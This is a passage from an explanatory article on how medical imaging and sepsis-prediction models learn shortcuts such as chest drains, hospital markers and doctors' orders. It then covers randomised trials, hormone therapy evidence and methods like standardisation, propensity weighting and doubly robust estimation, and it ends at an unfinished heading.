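When several features predict the outcome, a model tends to rely on the one that is easiest to learn. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual training procedure favours simple functions, and the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Which features are easy to learn depends on the network's design. For example, a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture.

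Testing a model on a random part of the data set aside for that purpose, as developers usually do, cannot reveal this fault. The stars in those pictures are still at the top right or bottom left, so a rule based on position scores as well as one based on shape. Unlike a shortcut, overfitting shows up in this test, because an overfitted model does badly on the test pictures.

### When the treatment is the shortcut

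Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, and 100 of them show a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and 60 of the 100 patients already have one. Another 18 patients among the other 900 have a drain for other reasons.

| | Drain | No drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 18 | 882 | 900 |

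A model that only detects drains flags 78 films, of which 60 show a collapsed lung, a precision of 77%. It finds 60% of the collapsed lungs (its sensitivity) and labels 94% of all films correctly. But it misses all 40 patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain, the ones who still need a diagnosis.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the true answer). A model that gives every film a 10% chance of showing a collapsed lung has a loss of 0.325. If it learns to give 77% to films with a drain and 4.3% to the rest, the loss falls by more than a third, to 0.207, though the model has learned nothing about lungs. Learning what a collapsed lung looks like would lower the loss further, but the signs can be much subtler than a drain. The 60 treated patients also now contribute less to learning those signs, because the model already gets them mostly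 right.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this pattern in a real network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the films in which it had missed a collapsed lung showed no chest drain. In the test set, 80% of the films with a collapsed lung showed a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

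A pure drain detector would score 0.5 on films without drains, so this network had learned something about lungs. Drains may not explain the whole gap. Doctors often leave small collapses to heal by themselves, and these are harder to see, so the untreated cases may be harder for any reader. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found gaps unrelated to treatment. A hip-fracture model from Adelaide caught 98% of fractures overall but 90% of the subtle ones. They use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subgroups like these, which an average score can conceal.

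### Models that recognise the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

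The network's AUC of 0.931 on the combined films was misleading. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, so much of its apparent skill came from telling the two sources apart. Ranking the films by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the films from these two sources. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of a film were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

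Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem by building five groups of 20,000 patients, with half of each group from each hospital system. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the split of cases between the two systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
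|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on films from the same hospitals. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 films there showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both sources did better in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on Mount Sinai (0.756) or the NIH (0.725) alone, though these margins overlap too. Pooling the data may well have helped, but the network's score of 0.931 on films from its training hospitals was not a reliable guide to its performance elsewhere.

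Early in the covid pandemic, several teams trained models to detect covid using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. Its positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific publications and websites, and its negative X-rays came from the NIH collection. The model did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. A model trained on the Valencia X-rays, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did badly on the other dataset. Simpler models had the same problem.

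DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative film. The model's predicted odds of covid rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell nearly 300-fold for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random same-sized patches had as large an effect. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, that doctors probably used such models rarely or not at all, since they usually diagnosed covid with a laboratory test.

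### Hip fractures and the route through the hospital

Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital system. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. From the pixels alone, the models predicted the scanner (AUC 1.00), whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) and whether the patient had a fracture (0.78). Variables describing hospital processes, such as the scanner and the order's priority, predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89. This would be expected if doctors send patients with a suspected fracture through a different route.

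The team then tested whether the image model was detecting fractures. They kept the 207 test films with a fracture and selected about as many without one, matching the two groups on progressively more characteristics.

| Matched on | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

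In the last row, the model does no better than guessing. A model that detected the fracture itself should have kept most of its score. The Adelaide model's AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, but that test was weaker because Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide team had also designed its model differently. It used about twice as many training examples, cropped each film to the hip joint, and kept that region at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model shrank the whole film to 299 × 299, which can erase a fine crack.

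If a model makes the diagnosis alone, including the fact that the patient is old and has fallen improves the prediction. But a doctor who combines the model's score with the same facts counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by treating the image score and the patient's data as independent evidence. The AUC was 0.84, a small loss compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

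### Pretraining and larger datasets

Pretraining did not prevent any of these failures. The chest, covid and hip networks all started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Language models of that period had the same weakness. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, which Google had pretrained on large amounts of text, beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by relying on cue words such as "not". Its score fell to chance when researchers removed the cues.

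These networks are tiny by 2026 standards. Zech and colleagues' network had about 7 million parameters, so its failures are poor evidence of how much today's large pretrained models rely on shortcut features. A larger model can represent subtler signs of disease, which should help. But in the 1,000-film example, detecting drains would lower its loss as much as a small model's. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still lists site-specific artefacts and traces of the care process among the causes of failure in medical imaging.

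### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctors

A doctor's order in an ordinary medical record can also serve as a shortcut, as the chest drain did. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can act sooner. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed it.

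Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They varied which predictions counted, and they treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
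|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that other data also reflected doctors' suspicions. A spokesperson for Epic replied that other organisations had reported better patient outcomes with the model, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's. Outcomes could improve even if the model ranks patients poorly, since an alert may prompt a hospital to improve its routines.

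The figure of 0.47 probably makes the model look worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score reached during the evaluation period. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while many patients without sepsis had days in which to reach a high score. In the top row, the bias favors the model, because patients with sepsis stayed about three times as long as the rest. But the timing problem also appears in the lead time, which is a simpler measure. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that alerts in two county emergency departments gave doctors a median lead time of zero minutes.

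Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when predictions had to come before the doctors' first order. This is a large improvement, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

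The result depends heavily on whether the model is evaluated per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version of the sepsis model when using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when counting every prediction separately.

Wong and colleagues labeled patients using the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspects is therefore labeled as not having sepsis. A model trained on this label learns partly to predict whom doctors will suspect, and leaving out predictions made after the doctors' first order does not change that.

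The label can also come later than the point at which clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 label time. A model that predicts the label two hours ahead could therefore still be too late to help.

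### Matching the remedy to the cause

Chest drains and sepsis orders are examples of leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information that exists only because the event has happened or somebody has recognised it. Developers can fix this by restricting the inputs to what will be available when the model makes its prediction. In the 1,000-film example, that means removing the 78 films with drains. Detecting drains then no longer helps the model, but the developers lose 60 of their 100 examples of a collapsed lung and may need to collect more.

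The fault in the covid X-rays came from data collection, so the remedy is to gather positive and negative cases in the same way and check them for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that test whether a property such as sharpness or contrast can separate the two classes. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

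If every positive film comes from one source and every negative film from another, later adjustment cannot correct this failure of overlap, because no source has both classes to compare. Labelling can create a milder version of the problem. At Mount Sinai, the software labelled a film as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This was a looser standard than the other hospitals used, so part of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate may reflect the wording of reports rather than disease.

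Confounding produced at least part of the hip-fracture shortcut. A fall makes a fracture more likely, and it also affects how urgently doctors order the film and which scanner the patient goes to. The scanner leaves traces in the image, so limiting the inputs to information available at prediction time doesn't remove them. Taking all the films from one hospital system didn't remove them either. Developers can balance the recorded common causes across the two classes, or include them as explicit inputs so that a doctor can see how much the image adds. They can also use training methods designed to ignore unstable features, or mark where the disease is on each training film. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that marking the disease improved results on films from elsewhere.

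### How to test for a shortcut

The most common test for shortcuts is to try the model at another hospital. This exposed the pneumonia and covid models, but it works only if the shortcut fails at the new site. A drain detector would keep its 77% precision and 60% sensitivity at any hospital with similar patients and habits. Zech and colleagues warned of this problem, and DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. A covid model could use either as a shortcut and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded, plausibly, that only a minority of their model's performance came from signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts like these.

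Matched test sets can catch shortcuts that work everywhere if someone recorded the right variables. Badgeley and colleagues would have found almost nothing wrong if they had matched only on age and sex.

Researchers can also hide or alter part of the input. If a model still detects pneumonia after a researcher blacks out the lungs, it must be using something else. Ranking films by hospital alone is an extreme version of this test, since it hides the whole image. Swapping the markers on the covid films instead changes a suspected shortcut and leaves the lungs alone. A swap can prove that a feature affects the prediction, but the researcher has to suspect the feature first, and a single pair of films cannot show how much of the model's overall accuracy depends on it.

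The most direct test of the drain detector is to score patients with and without a drain separately, which shows that the detector finds 0 of the 40 untreated cases. But hospital databases often do not record the relevant subgroup. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard method, which divides test films by recorded attributes, cannot find unrecorded subgroups.

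Software can search for shortcut features by clustering films according to the network's internal features. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with the collapsed-lung films, chest drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would soon have noticed the drains. The method failed on a set of bone X-rays. The network did much better on films showing metal implants than on those showing worn joints, but neither group was concentrated in one cluster, and a radiologist had to label them by hand.

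## The case for randomised experiments

Most tests for a shortcut catch only features that somebody has recorded or already suspects, and adjusting for confounders has the same limit. This limit is the main reason many researchers treat an observational estimate as a hypothesis at most and want a randomised trial before anyone acts on it. The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education uses to guide spending, likewise reserves its "strong" rating for evidence from randomised trials, according to *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026).

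### What a coin toss does to the selection term

The selection term is the gap between the treated and the untreated in mean Y(0), the outcome without treatment. A coin toss is unrelated to anything about the patient, including Y(0). Both groups are then random samples of the same patients, so their means have the same expected value:

E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated] = E[Y(0)] − E[Y(0)] = 0.

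Randomisation prevents severity, frailty and a doctor's hunch from biasing the comparison, whether or not the hospital records them. They can bias it only if they are related to who gets the drug, and a coin toss assigns the drug independently of all three. In the example hospital, a coin toss would give the drug to about half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones. About 17% of the treated and 23% of the untreated would die, which gives the correct difference of −6 percentage points.

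"In expectation" means on average over many repetitions. In a single trial, one group may get more of the severe patients by chance. The earlier formula for the selection term, ρ × σ / √(p(1 − p)), gives the size of the resulting error. Under a coin toss, the correlation ρ between treatment and Y(0) is zero on average, but in a single trial with N patients its typical size is 1/√N. More data therefore shrinks the selection term when assignment is random. It is typically about 1.9 points with 2,000 patients and about 0.19 with 200,000, compared with 20.4 when the doctors chose.

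Random assignment does not prevent bias that arises afterwards. Some patients stop taking their pills, and those who carry on may be healthier or more careful. Trial analysts therefore usually compare patients by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did later. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of assigning the treatment, which can be much smaller than the effect of taking it.

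### Hormone therapy and heart disease

By the 1990s, most studies of hormone use and heart disease had found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. One of the largest was the Nurses' Health Study, which sent questionnaires to US nurses every two years. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues followed 70,533 women in the study for up to 20 years and reported the results in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (2000). After adjustment for age, the risk of a heart attack or coronary death among current users was 0.54 times the risk among women who had never used hormones.

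Adjusting for smoking, weight and other risk factors raised the figure to 0.61, because the users were leaner and smoked less. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. A reader could reasonably have taken this as a sign that little confounding was left. Women on a combined pill of oestrogen and progestin also had a relative risk of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.85).

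The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combined pill in a randomised trial. According to *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), 8,506 women received the pill and 8,102 a placebo. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because the breast cancer result had crossed a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The rate of coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as high with the pill as with the placebo (1.02 to 1.63), or 7 extra cases per 10,000 women per year.

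The tendency of healthier women to choose hormones probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. In the nurses' data, the relative risk of stroke for the combined pill was 1.45, close to the trial's 1.41. If users were simply healthier in ways nobody recorded, the nurses' stroke figure should probably have been too low as well.

Part of the answer is when the studies began follow-up. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* explains that the cohort studies compared time on hormones with time off them. A trial instead compares women who start a treatment with women who do not, and follows both groups from that moment.

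Suppose 1,000 women start a pill and 1,000 similar women do not, and 100 women in each group have badly narrowed arteries. Without the pill, 10% of these vulnerable women have a heart attack each year, and nobody else does. The pill raises the figure to 30% in the first year and has no effect after that. In the first year, 30 users and 10 non-users have a heart attack. In the second year, 7 of the remaining 70 vulnerable users and 9 of the remaining 90 vulnerable non-users do. Researchers who began counting in the second year would think that the pill protected the heart, although 37 users and 19 non-users had a heart attack over the two years.

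The nurses' study was open to this error because it took each woman's hormone use from her latest questionnaire. A woman who started hormones and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire counted as a non-user. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that this limited what they could learn about the first months of use.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials. In each, they compared women who had just started the combined pill with eligible women who had not, and kept every woman in her original group. The rate of heart disease among the starters was 1.42 times that of the others in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 times over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18).

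On a logarithmic scale, moving from 0.64 to 0.96 closes just over half of the gap to the trial's 1.29. Hernán and colleagues argue that differences in follow-up and in time since menopause could largely explain the rest. They estimated a ratio of 0.84 for women who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. By their account, unrecorded confounding played a modest role in this cohort, though the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a larger one.

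Other researchers reached a similar view with other data. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) reports that the trial and a cohort study gave fairly similar results after adjusting for confounding and time since starting therapy, though some difference remained for stroke. In *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, Prentice (2008) found that both kinds of study show an early rise in heart disease.

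Confounding may have mattered more in studies of groups other than nurses. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* points out that ideas about youth and femininity influence who takes hormones, and cites a study whose results came close to those of the trials after adjustment for socioeconomic status. Socioeconomic differences may have been smaller among nurses because they share an occupation.

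So hormone therapy is a poorer example of pure confounding than its reputation suggests, but it is still a good argument for trials. Hernán and colleagues knew the trial's result when they chose their analysis. A reader in 2000 had a large, careful observational study with a narrow confidence interval, and could not tell from its adjustments that the result would not hold up.

The timing question is also unsettled. The gap between 0.84 and 1.12 could be chance (P = 0.08). In November 2025, US regulators began removing the boxed warnings from hormone products, partly because of a reanalysis of women who had started within ten years of menopause, according to HHS's *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings from Menopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025). OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reported that some doctors thought the process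 behind the decision was flawed.

Two new observational studies then gave different answers. In September 2026, US researchers who had followed about 2,700 women reported 22% less heart disease among hormone users, according to Infobae's *La terapia hormonal para la menopausia podría tener beneficios para la salud* (2026). The researchers warned against using the finding to support hormone use for prevention. In November, a study of more than 52,000 Israeli women found almost no difference, with heart disease or stroke in 4.4% of users and 4.6% of non-users, according to HealthDay's *Menopause Hormone Therapy Doesn't Increase Women's Heart Risk, Study Finds* (2026).

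### Flexible models and negative controls

Better models can adjust for far more than the nurses' questionnaires covered, including scans and doctors' notes. Tjandra and colleagues accept that this is useful, but they want researchers to treat the results as causal hypotheses and test them in trials or check them against known biology. They also warn that a flexible model can hide a false assumption.

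For example, a patient's room number may predict a hospital-acquired infection because the room's previous occupant was infected. Treating one patient then changes another's outcome, so a patient no longer has a single Y(1) and a single Y(0). A model will use the room number because it improves the predictions, and an analyst who doesn't know the ward may mistake it for a cause or for a sign that the drug works better in some patients. If patients received different doses and the analyst adjusts for dose as though it were a confounder, the adjustment can remove the drug's effect from the estimate.

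Checking overlap is also harder than it looks. The usual method is to train a model to predict who gets the treatment. If its predictions are very accurate, some kinds of patient almost always or almost never get treated, so overlap is poor. If its predictions are inaccurate, treatment may be close to random, or the model may be too crude to capture how doctors choose whom to treat.

Tjandra and colleagues recommend several checks. One is a null analysis, in which the researcher invents a treatment that cannot have had any effect and runs the whole method on it. The estimate should be near zero. Another is a negative control, a real treatment that experts know has no effect on the outcome. In a study of hormones and heart disease, for example, the researcher might use eye tests as the control. If women who have regular eye tests still appear to have fewer heart attacks after the adjustments,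 the adjustments have probably missed something about women who look after their health.

The negative control is more informative than the invented treatment. The researcher decides who "gets" the invented treatment, so it can reveal faults in the software or in the adjustment for recorded variables, but not the unrecorded reasons behind real prescriptions. A negative control can reveal the effect of those reasons if they also influence who gets the control treatment. Passing the negative-control test is weaker evidence than failing it, because women may have eye tests for quite different reasons from those that lead them to take hormones.

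Another check is to compare estimates from different models. This helps to catch an estimate that depends on one model's quirks, but a missing confounder will bias every model's estimate.

### Substitutes for a full trial

When a full trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes find or create a smaller amount of randomness.

**Random exploration** makes randomisation part of a system's routine operation. Suppose a shop's software offers a discount to 90% of its frequent customers and 10% of its occasional ones, choosing at random within each group. The offer raises the share who buy from 50% to 52% among frequent customers and from 5% to 10% among occasional ones. If there are 1,000 customers of each kind, 478 of the 1,000 who get the offer buy something, compared with 95 of the 1,000 who don't, so the offer seems to raise the share who buy by 38 percentage points.

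Because the software records the probabilities, an analyst can undo this by dividing each purchase by the customer's chance of being in that group. With the offer, 468 frequent and 10 occasional customers bought, which gives 468/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 620 purchases, or 31% of all 2,000 customers. Without it, 50 frequent and 45 occasional customers bought, which gives 50/0.1 + 45/0.9 = 550, or 27.5%. The difference of 3.5 points is the true average effect.

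This works if the recorded probabilities are correct, none of them is zero or one, and one customer's offer does not affect another's purchases. It measures the average effect on everyone who could have ended up in either group. The estimate gets noisy when some probabilities are small, since each of those 10 occasional buyers counts ten times. Exploration is acceptable only where both choices are acceptable, so a hospital should not randomly keep asthmatic patients with pneumonia out of intensive care.

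An **instrument** is something that changes who gets the treatment but has no other link to the outcome. Suppose a training programme invites a random half of eligible people. Of those invited, 50% enrol, compared with 20% of the rest, and the invited group later earns $600 more on average. If the invitation affects earnings only by getting people to enrol, the $600 difference comes from the 30% whose decision it changed, so the training raised their earnings by an average of $600/0.3 = $2,000.

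That figure applies only to people who enrolled because of the letter. It leaves out the 20% who would have enrolled anyway and the half who ignored the invitation. The calculation also assumes that the letter discouraged nobody from enrolling. Even a small effect of the letter on earnings, other than through enrolment, can bias the estimate substantially. If the letter also listed job vacancies that raised average earnings by $150, the estimate would be $500 too high. Researchers often use instruments that nobody randomised, such as the distance to a hospital, and must then also argue that people who live nearby are otherwise like people who live far away.

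**An eligibility cut-off** lets researchers compare people just above and below it. If a programme admits everyone who scores below 50 on a test, applicants who scored 49 and 51 should be much alike, except that only those with 49 got in. This requires that outcomes without the programme would change smoothly with the score, that applicants cannot fine-tune their scores to get in, and that no other scheme uses the same cut-off. The result is the effect on people near 50, and may not apply to someone who scored 20. Chetty and colleagues add that usable cut-offs are hard to find.

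### The objections to relying on trials

Trials are slow and expensive, so most decisions have to be made without them. Chetty and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job-training programmes in the United States have been tested in one. They propose filling the gap with adjusted estimates, to complement trials. Researchers have been comparing such estimates with trial results since LaLonde's work in 1986. A supporter of trials can fairly reply that the scarcity of trials does not make adjusted estimates more reliable, and that a programme with too many applicants could allocate its places by lottery at little extra cost.

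A more serious problem is that a trial randomises who gets a treatment, but usually not where or when. A trial of the Year Up United training programme in 2013–2014 found that it raised annual earnings by $9,627. Chetty and colleagues estimate gains of $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007, $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017 and $9,077 for those who enrolled in 2022, with large differences between cities. If these estimates are right, the trial's figure is almost twice the actual gain for the 2007 intake. The estimates for other years are observational, so by a strict standard they are hypotheses too. But there is no better figure for those years, and applying the trial's result to them would also be a guess, because it assumes that the effect never changes.

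A recent trial in Kenya shows both the strengths and the limits of randomisation. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model aid at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. The aid used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes as a clinician typed them, and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see most of the patients. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had the aid for one patient might use what they learned from it when treating the next patient without it.

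Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. The doctors who judged each case did not know whether the patient's clinician had the aid. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the aid and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

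The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, though neither is clearly different from no effect. They most likely differ because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the aid and 401 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. Randomisation balances the groups only on average, and large chance imbalances were much more likely with 103 officers to assign than with 9,691 patients.

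The trial also shows why the choice of outcome matters. Reviewers rated the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the aid. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, examined an almost identical tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe similar gains in record-keeping in that study, and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. These are proxy outcomes, recorded quantities that stand in for the outcome that matters. If the researchers had measured only these, the aid would have looked like a clear success for patients.

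The officers fully followed the aid's advice in only about 20% of 1,000 reviewed cases with a red signal. Comparing patient outcomes in those cases with outcomes in the rest would again be observational, because the officers chose when to follow the advice.

Agweyu and colleagues are cautious about applying the result elsewhere. Penda's clinics are urban and already audit their care, so the aid may have had less room to improve care than it would in a public clinic with fewer resources. They also call the result a benchmark for its time, because the trial tested one version of one model and the paper appeared more than a year after enrolment began.

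Rare outcomes are the hardest problem. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Their best estimate was 5 fewer, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Halving the effect that a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. Only 14 patients with the aid and 17 without it died or went into hospital. Simulations after the trial indicated that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

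Routine records could supply data on 100,000 patients cheaply, but the smaller an effect is, the more easily confounding can produce a false one of the same size. When 2% of patients have the outcome and half get the treatment, a correlation of 0.018 between treatment and Y(0) produces a false difference of 5 outcomes per 1,000 patients, as large as the effect the Kenyan team was trying to measure.

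## The case for adjusting for recorded differences

A false difference of 5 outcomes per 1,000 would matter much less if the true effect were 50 per 1,000, and many treatments have effects that large. Many records also now cover most of what influenced the choice of treatment. A doctor deciding on a drug relies mainly on symptoms, test results and past illnesses, and hospitals store much of this. If two patients have the same records and only one gets the drug, the reason may be unrelated to their prospects, such as which doctor was on duty. A researcher could then compare such patients almost as if the drug had been assigned at random.

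Chetty and colleagues make the strongest recent case for this view. The comparison groups that LaLonde used in 1986 came from surveys of at most about 16,000 people, with little information on past earnings. Chetty and colleagues used the tax records of 327 million American adults. They could therefore use each trainee's long work history, industry, demographics and neighbourhood to predict what that person would have earned without the programme. They accept that the records omit motivation, which affects both enrolment and earnings. But motivated and unmotivated people probably have different work histories, so adjusting for work history should also remove part of the difference in motivation. Their estimates were about as accurate as those of the 37 trials they used as a check.

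Another advantage, according to Imbens and Xu, is that unconfoundedness concerns only how people came to be treated, not the shape of the relationship between, say, age and earnings. Analysts can therefore use knowledge of the subject to argue about how people came to be treated, and use flexible models to estimate the relationship.

### Why the effect becomes computable

Let X stand for the recorded covariates, and suppose that a treated person's recorded outcome is their Y(1) and an untreated person's is their Y(0). If unconfoundedness holds, then for any value x of the covariates:

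mean Y(1) of everyone with X = x
= mean Y(1) of the treated with X = x
= mean recorded outcome of the treated with X = x.

The first step uses unconfoundedness: among people with the same covariates, the treated are no different from the rest in their Y(1). The second holds because Y(1) is what the records show for treated people. Overlap guarantees that there are some treated people with X = x to average. The same argument gives the mean Y(0) from the untreated. Write m₁(x) and m₀(x) for these two means. Then

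average treatment effect = Σ [m₁(x) − m₀(x)] × P(x),

where P(x) is the share of the population with covariates x. Everything on the right can be calculated from the records.

The assumptions make an effect identifiable. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines this to mean that any two explanations that produce the same records also imply the same effect. Without unconfoundedness, the effect is not identifiable. At the hospital that had not recorded severity, for example, a harmful drug and a helpful one could produce the same death rates.

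### Three ways to calculate it

The formula above is standardisation. In the example hospital, half of the 2,000 patients are severe and half are mild, so the expected death rates are

- if everyone gets the drug: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%
- if nobody does: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 6% = 23%.

The effect is −6 percentage points, as it should be.

Inverse-propensity weighting, the method that recovered the effect of the shop's discount, gives the same answer without predicting outcomes. The analyst divides the deaths in each group by the patients' chance of being in that group. For treated patients, this chance is the propensity score, the probability of being treated given the recorded covariates. It is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones.

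- Treated: 240/0.8 + 8/0.2 = 300 + 40 = 340 deaths, or 17% of 2,000.
- Untreated: 80/0.2 + 48/0.8 = 400 + 60 = 460 deaths, or 23% of 2,000.

Standardisation fails if the outcome model is wrong, and weighting fails if the propensity scores are wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the two so that either one can be wrong. It starts with the outcome model's predictions and then adds a correction, the weighted average of the model's errors:

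death rate if everyone is treated = average of m₁(X) + average of T × (Y − m₁(X)) / e(X).

T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, Y is 1 for patients who died and 0 for survivors, and e(X) is the propensity score. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a 20% risk of death for every treated patient.

| | Treated patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Difference | Difference ÷ propensity score |
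|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 160 | 240 | +80 | +100 |
| Mild | 200 | 40 | 8 | −32 | −160 |

The last column adds up to −60 deaths among 2,000 patients, or −3 percentage points. The estimate is 20% − 3% = 17%, which is correct.

Now suppose the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly uses a propensity score of 0.5 for everyone. The predicted deaths match the actual ones in both groups, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 17%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the correction is (80 − 32)/0.5 = 96 deaths, or 4.8 points, and the estimate is 24.8%, the same as the raw death rate of the treated. Double robustness means that only one of the two models has to be right, but it does not help if both are badly wrong.

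### Double machine learning

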